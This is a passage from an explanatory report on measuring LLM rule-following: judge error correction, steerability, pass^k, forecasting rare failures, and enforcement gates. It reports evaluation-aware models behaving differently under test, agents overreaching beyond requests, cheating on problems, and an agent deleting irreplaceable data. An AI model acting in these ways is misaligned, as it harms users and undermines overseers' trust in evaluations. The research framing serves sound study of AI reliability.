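*n* is the number of outputs. To get *D*ⱼ, one subtracts the overall average from each score in session *j* and adds up the results. If the scores in a session tend to fall on the same side of the average, these differences accumulate and the standard error grows, whereas if the outputs are unrelated, the differences largely cancel. The clustered formula also needs a reasonable number of sessions. Bowyer and colleagues found that it still produced intervals that were too narrow in small samples, and that only a Bayesian model that included the clusters had the right coverage throughout. Twenty sessions may well be too few for Miller's version, and the simplest remedy is to run more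 sessions and score fewer replies in each.

### More tasks or more repeats

A team with a fixed budget can test many messages once or a few messages many times. Miller gives a formula for the number of questions *n* needed to detect a difference δ. With the usual standards, a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real effect, and with *K* repeats in both conditions, it comes to

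$$n\approx\frac{7.8}{\delta^2}\left(\omega^2+\frac{u_0+u_1}{K}\right)$$

ω² is the variance of the true difference from question to question, and *u*₀ and *u*₁ are the variances between repeated answers to the same question in each condition. More repeats shrink only the last term. In one of Miller's examples, with 198 questions, going from one answer to ten per question reduces the smallest detectable difference from 13.2 to 7.5 points. Even an unlimited number of repeats would only reduce it to about 6.6.

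Khatri used far fewer tasks, giving 15 coding tasks to Claude Code and 17 to Codex. The study used three repeats in each condition and averaged them so that each task counted once. In simulations, this design detected even a 30-point effect on success only 57% of the time. Detecting a 10-point effect reliably would take roughly 120 to 200 tasks. Going from three repeats to ten raised the simulated chance of detecting a 15-point effect from 13% to 58%, which doesn't support Khatri's conclusion that extra repeats barely help. Even so, repeats can't replace a wider range of tasks.

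The difficulty of the tasks matters as much as their number. A helpful file can't raise the success rate on a task the agent always completes, and it may not help enough to produce a success on one the agent always fails. Khatri found that on 6 of the 15 tasks given to both agents, only one agent had both successes and failures. A set of tasks chosen to be informative for one agent may therefore be nearly useless for another.

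### When the judge makes mistakes

So far we have treated the counts of 20 and 6 as exact. In practice, a person or a model has to decide whether each reply contains an invented date, and both make mistakes. Even Nepal and colleagues' trained annotators disagreed about most of the turns that either of them marked as a challenge.

Two numbers describe a judge's accuracy. *Sensitivity* is the share of real failures that the judge flags, and *specificity* is the share of acceptable replies that it passes. If the true failure rate is θ, the judge will report a rate of

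$$p=\theta\times\text{sensitivity}+(1-\theta)(1-\text{specificity})$$

Rearranging this gives the true rate, a correction that epidemiologists have used since 1978 for imperfect medical tests:

$$\theta=\frac{p+\text{specificity}-1}{\text{sensitivity}+\text{specificity}-1}$$

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies the correction to model judges, using the example of a judge with 90% sensitivity and 70% specificity. If the retailer's assistant truly fails in 10% of conversations without the rule and 3% with it, this judge would report failure rates of 36% (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.3) and 31.8%. Most of the replies it flags would be acceptable. The difference shrinks from 7 points to 4.2, and the rule seems to leave 88% of the failures in place instead of 30%. The correction recovers the true rates, since (0.36 − 0.3)/0.6 is 10% and (0.318 −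 0.3)/0.6 is 3%.

When failures are rare, specificity matters much more than sensitivity, because most replies are acceptable and could be flagged by mistake. With a specificity of 95%, the same judge would flag 13.5% and 7.6% of replies. These rates are much closer to the true ones, but they still make the rule look less effective than it is.

To find out how accurate the judge is, people have to label a sample of replies that the judge has also scored. Lee and colleagues give an interval that accounts for the uncertainty from both this sample and the main test. They also advise labelling a few acceptable and a few failing replies first, then labelling more of whichever kind contributes more uncertainty. When failures are rare, this will usually be the acceptable replies.

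The correction removes the average error but not the noise from a poor judge. Suppose the staff know that the judge's sensitivity is exactly 90% and its specificity exactly 70%. With 200 conversations per condition, their corrected estimate for the rule is still 7 ± 15 points, and they would need about ten times as many conversations to match the precision of perfect scoring. In this case it may be cheaper to have people read all 400 replies.

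A more serious problem arises when the judge is more accurate in one condition than in the other, because this can reverse the result. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) compared Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B on biology questions with known answers. Gemma was 4.8 points more accurate, but the judge, Mistral Large, was much worse at scoring Gemma's answers and put it 12.7 points behind. Applying one correction to both models increased the error, putting Gemma 33 points behind. Using separate human labels for each model and a different correction method correctly put Gemma ahead, but overstated its lead at 14.9 points.

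Fiedler did not test prompts, but a rule can easily have the same effect on a judge. Suppose the delivery rule makes the assistant often write "I can't see a date, but orders normally arrive within a few days", and the judge mistakes some of these replies for invented dates. If the judge's specificity falls from 95% to 88%, it will report failure rates of 13.5% without the rule and 14.3% with it. The rule would then seem to increase failures slightly, even though it prevents most of them. To catch this, the staff need human labels from both conditions. Fiedler recommends reporting sensitivity and specificity separately for each side of a comparison. If they differ clearly or the judge is poor, Fiedler recommends making a weaker claim rather than picking the correction with the most favourable result.

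### Other wordings of the rule

A test of one sentence shows only what that sentence does, so the staff need to try several ways of telling the assistant not to invent dates before they can claim that the instruction works. Kim and colleagues cite studies, including work by Sclar and others from 2023, in which changes of format alone produced large differences in performance. Murray and colleagues showed with reworded sums, and Eliav with rules in flowing prose, that more recent models still have this weakness.

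A reasonable approach is to write perhaps five equivalent versions of the rule, run them all on the same messages, and report the range of failure rates as well as the average. If the rates fall between 2% and 4%, the wording hardly matters, but if they run from 1% to 9%, the average is a poor guide to how a sixth version would do. The best wording may also differ between systems. In *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) had models write rules files for coding projects, using two different sets of instructions. Neither set was consistently better across agents and tasks, and Claude Code did better with files written to the instructions of its competitor Codex.

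Anyone who picks the best of several wordings should test it again on new messages, because its first result was probably partly luck. If five wordings all have a true failure rate of 3% and each is tested on 200 conversations, the lowest measured rate will average about 1.7% by chance.

### Steerability indices

Researchers who compare many models on many traits want one number for how far a prompt can move each model. Miehling, Desmond and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Prompt Steerability of Large Language Models*, proposed such a measure. They put a chosen number of statements in the system prompt as principles, such as "It's important to do a thorough job in your work". They then asked whether the model would say other statements about the same trait, some for it and some against. From the answers they estimated a distribution for how strongly the model shows the trait, which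 they call its profile. The steerability index towards the trait is

$$\gamma=\frac{W(p,\,p_{\max})-W(p_k,\,p_{\max})}{W(p_{\max},\,p_{\min})}$$

Here *p* is the model's profile without any principles, and *p*ₖ is its profile with *k* of them. *p*_max is the profile it would have if every answer pointed towards the trait, and *p*_min is the profile if every answer pointed away from it. *W* is the Wasserstein distance, the least work needed to turn one distribution into another, where work is the amount of probability moved times the distance it moves. The index is the fraction of the full range that the prompt moved the model. It is zero if nothing changed and negative if the model moved the wrong way. A second index measures steering away from the trait in the same way.

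If each profile is a single rate, the formula reduces to the difference in percentage points. It divides by the full range, although Miehling and colleagues describe the index as relative to the room that a model has left to move. A model that goes from 90% to 95% gets an index of about 0.05, and one that goes from 20% to 60% gets about 0.40, although both covered half the distance to 100%. A low index can thus mean that a model resists the prompt or that it already behaved as the prompt asks, and a reader needs to see the baseline next to the index to tell which. Miehling and colleagues report that many models of the time were hard to steer, partly because their baselines were lopsided and partly because they moved more easily in one direction than the other.

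Miehling and colleagues increase the number of principles step by step and plot a curve of behaviour against the amount of instruction. A developer could do the same with an ordinary prompt to see whether a fifth sentence about delivery dates has any effect beyond that of the first four.

### Changed behaviour and better results

An assistant that refuses to discuss deliveries would never invent a date, so the staff should also count how often it gives the correct date when the record has one, and how often customers have to ask again. Kim and colleagues measured separately how much more often a prompt makes a model answer "contradiction" and how many more of the true contradictions it finds. A fair assessment also has to count false alarms, because a model that always answered "contradiction" would find every true one.

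Gloaguen and colleagues measured how coding agents behaved and how often they succeeded with and without a context file, which is a repository rules file such as AGENTS.md. They tested four combinations of agent and model on 300 tasks from popular Python projects and 138 new tasks from 12 less familiar projects whose developers had written a context file. Each agent worked without a file, with a model-generated one and, on the new tasks, with the developers' own. An agent succeeded if its finished code passed the tests.

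When given a file, the agents ran more tests, searched and read more files, and used more of the project's own tools. They used uv, a program for managing Python packages, 1.6 times per task when the file mentioned it and fewer than 0.01 times when it didn't. Part of that gap must come from the projects, since developers who use uv are the ones who mention it. Generated files raised the average cost by 20% on the popular projects and 23% on the new tasks.

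Success rates changed little. Generated files lowered them by 0.5 points on the popular projects and 2 points on the new tasks, while developers' files raised them by 2.4 points. None of these changes was statistically significant (p = 0.87, 0.37 and 0.21). Gloaguen and colleagues conclude that context files don't improve performance, which is a little too strong for the developers' files. A gain of 2.4 points with a p-value of 0.21 gives a confidence interval of very roughly −1 to +6 points, so a modest benefit remains possible. The developers' files also did significantly better than the generated ones (p = 0.038).

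The effect may have been small partly because the context files contained little that the agents couldn't find themselves. Many files described the layout of the project, yet agents with a file took about as many steps to reach the code they had to change as agents without one, and GPT-5.1 mini took more. It often spent the extra steps looking for and rereading the context file, which was already in its context.

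Khatri's smaller study also found little effect on success. Claude Code solved 53.3% of its runs without a file and 55.6% with the full file in the system prompt. Codex solved 58.8% without the file and 56.9% with it at the start of the user's message. Khatri examined runs that had narrowly failed and found that the cause was usually a mistake in design or wiring that no fact in the file would have prevented. Behaviour did change in one project, where the file warns that the full set of tests takes over 20 minutes. Claude Code ran the full set 3.7 times per run without the file and 2.4 times with it, and finished in about 23% less time. Khatri found this only while looking for explanations afterwards, and the result comes from a handful of tasks.

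Khatri suggests that earlier studies disagree about context files because their tasks were informative for different agents, and describes Gloaguen and colleagues' study as one of Claude agents. But three of the four models in that study came from OpenAI or Alibaba. A simpler explanation is that the studies measured different things. The study that reported a benefit looked at running time and output length, which a file could improve without helping the agent solve more tasks.

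Whether these results count against a context file depends on why its author wrote it. If a team needed its agent to use uv, the file worked, and passing tests doesn't measure whether code follows conventions like that one. But a team that wanted more bugs fixed has paid around a fifth more and may not have got any extra fixes.

### Will the result hold in use?

Khatri's results apply to Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5 at the time of the study. Gloaguen and colleagues tested only Python, which is well represented in training data, and a file might help more with a rarer language. Khatri also put the file directly into the prompt, which is more forceful than leaving it in the project for the agent to find. The retailer's test messages need to resemble real ones in length, language and mood. If staff write them all as polite single questions, the result may not apply to an angry customer on the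 sixth message.

A model may also recognise that it is being tested and behave differently from how it would with a real customer. Test conversations often contain clues, such as made-up company names, repeated templates or a customer who raises the forbidden subject in the first sentence. Suppose the assistant recognises half the test conversations and never invents a date in those. True failure rates of 10% without the rule and 3% with it would then appear as 5% and 1.5%. The risk ratio would still be 0.30, but the risk difference and the miss rate would be half their real size. If recognition only made the assistant follow the rule more carefully, the measured rates would be 10% and 1.5%, and every measure would exaggerate the rule's effect.

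The staff can reduce this risk by using messages from real customers, with personal details removed. They can also ask another model to tell the test conversations from real ones. If it succeeds, the assistant might be able to as well. A stronger check, which avoids the artificial setting, is to switch the rule on for a random half of real conversations and compare the two halves. This leaves half the conversations without the rule, which may be acceptable for a rule about delivery dates but would be hard to justify for one that prevents serious harm.

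## What the remaining failures amount to in use

A rule that fails 2% of the time may be adequate for the retailer's assistant, which seldom faces more than one refund request in a conversation. An agent that has to follow the rule at every step of a long job needs a much lower failure rate, and so does any system whose mistakes are irreversible.

### Misses over a long task

If an agent misses with probability *q* on each action, and the actions are independent, the chance of at least one miss in *n* actions is

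$$1-(1-q)^n$$

The product rule also applies when a model must follow one instruction over many actions, rather than many instructions in one reply. With a 2% miss rate per action, a task of 50 actions has a 64% chance of at least one miss.

| Miss rate per action | 10 actions | 50 actions | 200 actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 18% | 64% | 98% |
| 1% | 10% | 39% | 87% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 5% | 18% |
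| 0.01% | 0.1% | 0.5% | 2% |

Real misses tend to cluster, so they spoil fewer tasks than the formula predicts. Suppose an agent's tasks take 50 actions each. In one task out of ten, something raises its miss rate to 20%, and in the rest it never misses. The overall miss rate is still 2%, but only about 10% of tasks contain a miss, and those contain ten on average. Clustering is better for a team that can discard a bad run and start again, and worse for one whose customers would forgive one miss but not ten.

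*Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,518 agent runs for mistakes in the task itself, rather than breaches of a prompt. In coding and computer work, a step was about 11 to 14 times as likely to be wrong after a wrong step as after a correct one. Such clustering leaves few additional tasks free of mistakes. With a twelvefold ratio and an overall miss rate of 2%, a 50-action task would still have a 56% chance of at least one miss, because a streak can start at any action. Differences in difficulty between tasks have a larger effect on how many tasks are free of mistakes. They probably also account for part of the measured ratio, since a difficult run contains many wrong steps even if one mistake doesn't lead to another.

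Wan, Nourian and colleagues at Postman, a software company, compared the independence formula with actual results in *APIFlow-Bench* (2026). They gave 19 models jobs that involved sending requests to simulated online services. A typical job was to renew an expired login and then fetch a reading. The models did the subtasks singly and in chains of up to 20. Multiplying the pass rates for single subtasks predicted 41.4% success on chains of 20, but the models achieved 74.4%.

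Part of this gap comes from the scoring. A chain's score depends only on its last subtask and the earlier steps that later ones need. The median successful run on a 20-subtask chain made just 14 requests, so the agents evidently didn't face 20 separate chances to fail. The result is a good reason not to multiply subtask success rates as if errors were independent, but it doesn't show that errors would be as strongly correlated in a task where every step is checked. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of long-running agents, treats independence as a useful starting assumption rather than an established law. It suggests that runs tend either to go well or to go badly wrong.

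### Succeeding every time

The average success rate doesn't show whether an assistant will treat the tenth customer with a given request as it treated the first. Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, introduced a measure for this called pass^k, the chance that all *k* independent attempts at a task succeed, averaged over tasks. With *T* tasks, *n* attempts at each and *c*ₜ successes on task *t*, the estimate is

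$$\text{pass}^k=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\binom{c_t}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}$$

If an agent succeeds in 4 of 5 attempts at one task, pass^2 for that task is 60%, because both attempts succeed in 6 of the 10 possible pairs. When *k* is 1, pass^*k* is the average success rate. The similarly named pass@*k* is the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds. It suits a programmer who can test several attempts and keep the best, but not a customer who has already received a wrong answer and gets no benefit from the other attempts.

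Two assistants with the same average success rate can differ greatly on pass^k. An assistant with a 90% chance of success on every task has a pass^8 of 43%, while one that always succeeds on nine tasks in ten and always fails on the tenth has a pass^8 of 90%. Staff can also do more about the second assistant's failures, because they can find the tasks it fails and send them to a person.

Yao and colleagues tested agents that had a shop's or an airline's policy in the prompt and dealt with simulated customers. GPT-4o succeeded on about 61% of the retail tasks on average, but its pass^8, the chance of succeeding in all eight attempts at the same task, was about 25%. If it had had a 61% chance of success on every task, its pass^8 would have been about 2%, so it must have handled a fair number of tasks correctly almost every time. The scoring compared the final database with the correct one and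 checked the replies for required information. An agent could therefore pass after returning an item without the confirmation that the policy required, so these figures don't measure how often agents followed the policy.

In 2026, Wan and colleagues ran 19 models five times on each of 467 tasks. The share of tasks a model solved at least once varied little, from 85% to 92%, but the share it solved all five times ranged from 42% to 86%. GPT-5.4 mini averaged 68.5% across runs but solved only 42.2% of tasks all five times, whereas for the leading models the gap was only 1.8 to 3.8 points. If a model averaging 88% had the same chance of success on every task, it would solve only 53% of them all five times. The leading models therefore failed mostly on the same tasks each time.

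Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) were more pessimistic in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, finding that two years of new models had brought only a small improvement in overall reliability. They ran 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on 165 general research tasks and 26 airline tasks from τ-bench, with five attempts at each. Reliability improved moderately on the airline tasks and barely at all on the research tasks. Consistency remained low even in the newest models. Rewording an instruction without changing its meaning still affected many models' success, though the latest models were modestly better.

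Their consistency score for a task is (2*p*−1)², where *p* is the share of successful attempts. It is 1 if all attempts succeed or all fail, and 0 if half succeed. If a model used to fail a task every time and its newer version solves it four times in five, the score drops from 1 to 0.36, although most users would prefer the newer version. Some of the low consistency may therefore come from models that are starting to solve harder tasks. Rabanser and colleagues found that smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, and attribute this to the larger models' wider choice of solutions. Larger models starting to solve harder tasks may also help explain it.

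The overall reliability score also leaves out rule violations, because averaging could hide rare but severe ones. Their frequency is the closest thing in the study to a miss rate. On the airline tasks, the newest models broke rules, such as those on identity checks and refund amounts, much less often than older ones. Wrong amounts were the most common violation. This evidence is thin, since there were only 26 tasks and a model judged the results.

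### What a clean test shows

If the retailer's staff run 300 independent test conversations and find no unauthorised promise, they can rule out miss rates above about 1% at 95% confidence. With a true miss rate of *p*, the chance of a clean test is (1−*p*)³⁰⁰, which is 4.9% when *p* is 1%. In a million similar conversations, a 1% rate would mean about 10,000 unauthorised promises. The true rate may be far lower, or even zero, but 300 conversations can't show that.

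When no trial fails, the upper limit on the failure rate is about 3 divided by the number of trials. Ruling out a rate of one in 1,000 takes about 3,000 conversations without a failure, and ruling out one in a million takes about 3 million.

The trials also have to be independent, and clustered results count as fewer trials. Wan and colleagues faced a similar problem. On some chains, all 19 models failed all five attempts. Treating these as 95 independent attempts would put the chance of success below about 3%. But repeated attempts by one model are not independent, so they counted the 19 models instead and got an upper limit of 14.6%. Many of those models share a developer, and counting only the roughly seven separate lines of development raised the limit to 34.8%.

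### Forecasting failures too rare to see

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) get more information from each test message. A single reply shows only whether the behaviour occurred. Many replies to the same message, or the model's own token probabilities, can show how likely the behaviour was, even if the chance was, for example, one in 1,000. Jones and colleagues call this chance the message's *elicitation probability*, and they use the highest values from a small test to predict the highest values in a large deployment.

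They convert each elicitation probability *p* into a score, −log(−log *p*), which rises with *p*. If the distribution has a tail of a common, regular type, the score that only one message in *n* exceeds rises linearly with log *n*. They fit a line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it to larger *n*.

For the retailer, suppose one test message in 100 has at least a 0.1% chance of producing a promise, and one in 1,000 has at least a 1% chance. −log *p* then falls from 6.9 to 4.6, or to two thirds of its value. On a straight line, it falls by the same factor with every further tenfold increase in messages. The riskiest message in 10,000 should then have about a 4.6% chance of producing a promise, and the riskiest in 100,000 about 13%, even though a test with one reply per message might well have produced no promises.

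The main experiments used requests for instructions to make dangerous chemical and biological substances. With 900 requests, the method predicted the highest probability among 90,000 requests to within a factor of ten in 86% of cases. Accuracy was lower across all the test sizes. Forecasts for specific harmful outputs were off by a factor of about 50 on average, so some must have been very far off. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the requests.

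In a further experiment, Jones and colleagues varied the system prompt instead of the user's message. They had a model write 100,000 system prompts for assistants in fields such as sales and medicine, then gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet multiple-choice questions with each prompt, such as whether to accept changes that would temporarily shut it down. Their forecast of the highest probability of a bad answer was off by 5 percentage points on average. The error was 14 points when no prompt in the small test had pushed that probability above 50%, which is when a developer most needs a forecast. Answers to invented multiple-choice questions may also be a poor guide to what an assistant does in real work.

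The method assumes that deployment messages come from the same distribution as the test messages. An attacker who adapts to the model's replies would break this assumption, and so might a new product that attracts a different kind of customer. The method also needs a regular tail and a test large enough to reach it. Jones and colleagues checked forecasts over at most three orders of magnitude, so extrapolating from 1,000 messages to a billion relies on the line staying straight well beyond any point they tested. For the retailer, the practical obstacle is probably staff time. A promise can take many forms, so staff would have to draw a hundred or more replies to each message and judge them all.

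### Wording, training and outside checks

A developer who finds the remaining failure rate too high can reword the rule, use a better-trained model, or add a check outside the model. Rewording is the easiest and sometimes greatly reduces failures, as it did for GPT-5's cheating on short problems, but similar wording helped far less on large software projects.

Training on the same principles can make behaviour hold up better under pressure. The character-training experiment showed this for personas, and Mu and colleagues found that further training improved adherence to system prompts. Rabanser and colleagues found that violations fell across model generations while consistency barely improved, and they suggest that developers deliberately trained for safety. But most businesses that rent a model can't retrain it, and a trained model still fails some of the time.

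An outside check works on the model's output or actions, whatever produced them. *ContextCov* (Sharma, 2026) describes a system that turns a repository's rules file into such checks. A model first rewrites each rule so that it makes sense alone, because "Use pytest" under the headings "Backend" and "Testing" applies only to backend tests. For each rule that can be checked automatically, other models then write a small program to check it. Some of these programs block forbidden commands before they run. Others inspect the finished code and report each violation to the agent, which gets up to five rounds to correct its work.

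In the main test, a coding agent running on GPT-5.2 attempted 300 tasks from 12 Python projects:

| Method | Final code with no violations | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| Rules file in the prompt | 67.0% | 53.0% |
| Rules file plus a model as critic | 50.3% | 52.3% |
| Rules file plus executable checks | 88.3% | 57.3% |

The executable checks cut the share of tasks with a violation from 33% to under 12%. Violations of rules about commands and project structure disappeared, and all the remaining violations concerned the source code. The agent also solved slightly more tasks, so the checks don't seem to have hindered it.

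The 88.3% probably overstates how well the agent followed the rules. The same checks gave the agent feedback and scored its code, so the figure measures how well it learned to satisfy the checks. People who reviewed a sample of 384 violations that the checks had flagged in existing code agreed with 83% of them. The model critic found no problems in 30% of the code from the checked runs, barely more than the 29% for code from the prompt alone.

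The critic's poor result is also doubtful. Sharma gives the same figures for the critic's runs under both scoring methods: 151 clean results out of 300 (50.3%) and an average of 1.01 violations. These figures may therefore come from the critic's own verdicts rather than the executable checks. If so, the table doesn't show that a critic makes compliance worse.

These checks suit countable rules. A program can recognise a forbidden command, but it can't easily tell whether one component improperly uses another's stored data, because that depends on what the code is for. Sharma leaves such rules to a model, which only issues warnings because it may be wrong. A rule like "challenge the user gently" would also need a judge, and judges make errors. Even a simple rule can be hard to turn into a check. ContextCov turns "Use pnpm" into a ban on three rival tools throughout the project, which may be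 more than the rule's author meant. Sharma also says the system is not a security sandbox, since it is meant for a well-intentioned agent that makes mistakes.

Developers can instead have the software ask a person before each risky action, but people often approve actions that go beyond what they requested. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people without a professional software background supervise an agent through a simulated day. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond what the user had requested. One group set rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules. In this group, 148 of the excessive actions (about 60%) went ahead, and participants had personally approved 133 of them.

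This group blocked 20 percentage points less of the overreach than people who approved every action separately, and 14.5 points less than an automatic reviewer. Participants may have been more relaxed because no real money or files were at risk. But most of the overreach went through even though the software enforced their decisions perfectly. An "allow" or "never" rule decides a case in advance, but only "never" blocks the action. The other 15 excessive actions ran automatically under "allow" rules.

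### Cheap mistakes and boundaries that must hold

Many businesses can reasonably rely on a prompt alone. If the retailer's assistant misses an instruction about tone in 8% of replies, 80 customers in 1,000 read something slightly stiff or too chatty. A model that checked every reply and wrongly rejected 5% of the good ones would hold up 46 acceptable replies to catch at most 80 flawed ones. The check would cost money and delay every reply for very little benefit. The same reasoning applies to drafts, summaries and suggested code that someone reads before using. Rabanser and colleagues point out that coding assistants became popular despite their unreliability because a person reviews the output first.

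This argument depends on somebody noticing the mistake while it is still easy to correct, and agents are not good at noticing it themselves. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) had a model annotate 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. In 72% of the runs, the record contained evidence against the error before the run failed, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. Restoring the agent's own state to an earlier point would have been enough in only 35 of the 95 runs, mostly because the fault lay in a plan or policy that the restored agent would have followed again.

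The case for enforcement is strongest where one miss does lasting damage. If an agent deletes live data in one session in 10,000, and a company runs 1,000 sessions a month, the chance of at least one deletion within a year is 70%. Such damage may not show up in success rates. In one run that Rahman and colleagues describe, an agent ran out of disk space and cleared the largest directory it could find. This destroyed the only copy of a long-running experiment, including weeks of computation, but the run counted as solved.

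Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, points out that a warning in the prompt does not remove any of an agent's capabilities. Jarmak distinguishes a review that records a rejection from a gate that stops the rejected action from running. Dhuri's experiment used a gate, which blocked all five attempts to cross a forbidden boundary. However, a gate has to cover the right actions, and one that blocks too much will stop useful work. Jarmak recommends extending an agent's authority one class of action at a time, so that a good record with test files does not give it access to payments.

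A single policy can contain rules of both sorts. In τ-bench, the software rejects a payment method that isn't in the customer's profile, but leaves the agent to work out how many bags the customer must pay for. The retailer could have its payment system refuse any refund without a staff member's approval, and leave tone to the prompt. It could combine the prompt with a filter for unauthorised promises, which no payment control can prevent. If 2% of conversations contain such a promise despite the prompt, and the filter catches nine in ten, about 2 conversations in 1,000 will still contain one. The figure will be higher if the unusual wordings that get past the prompt also tend to get past the filter.
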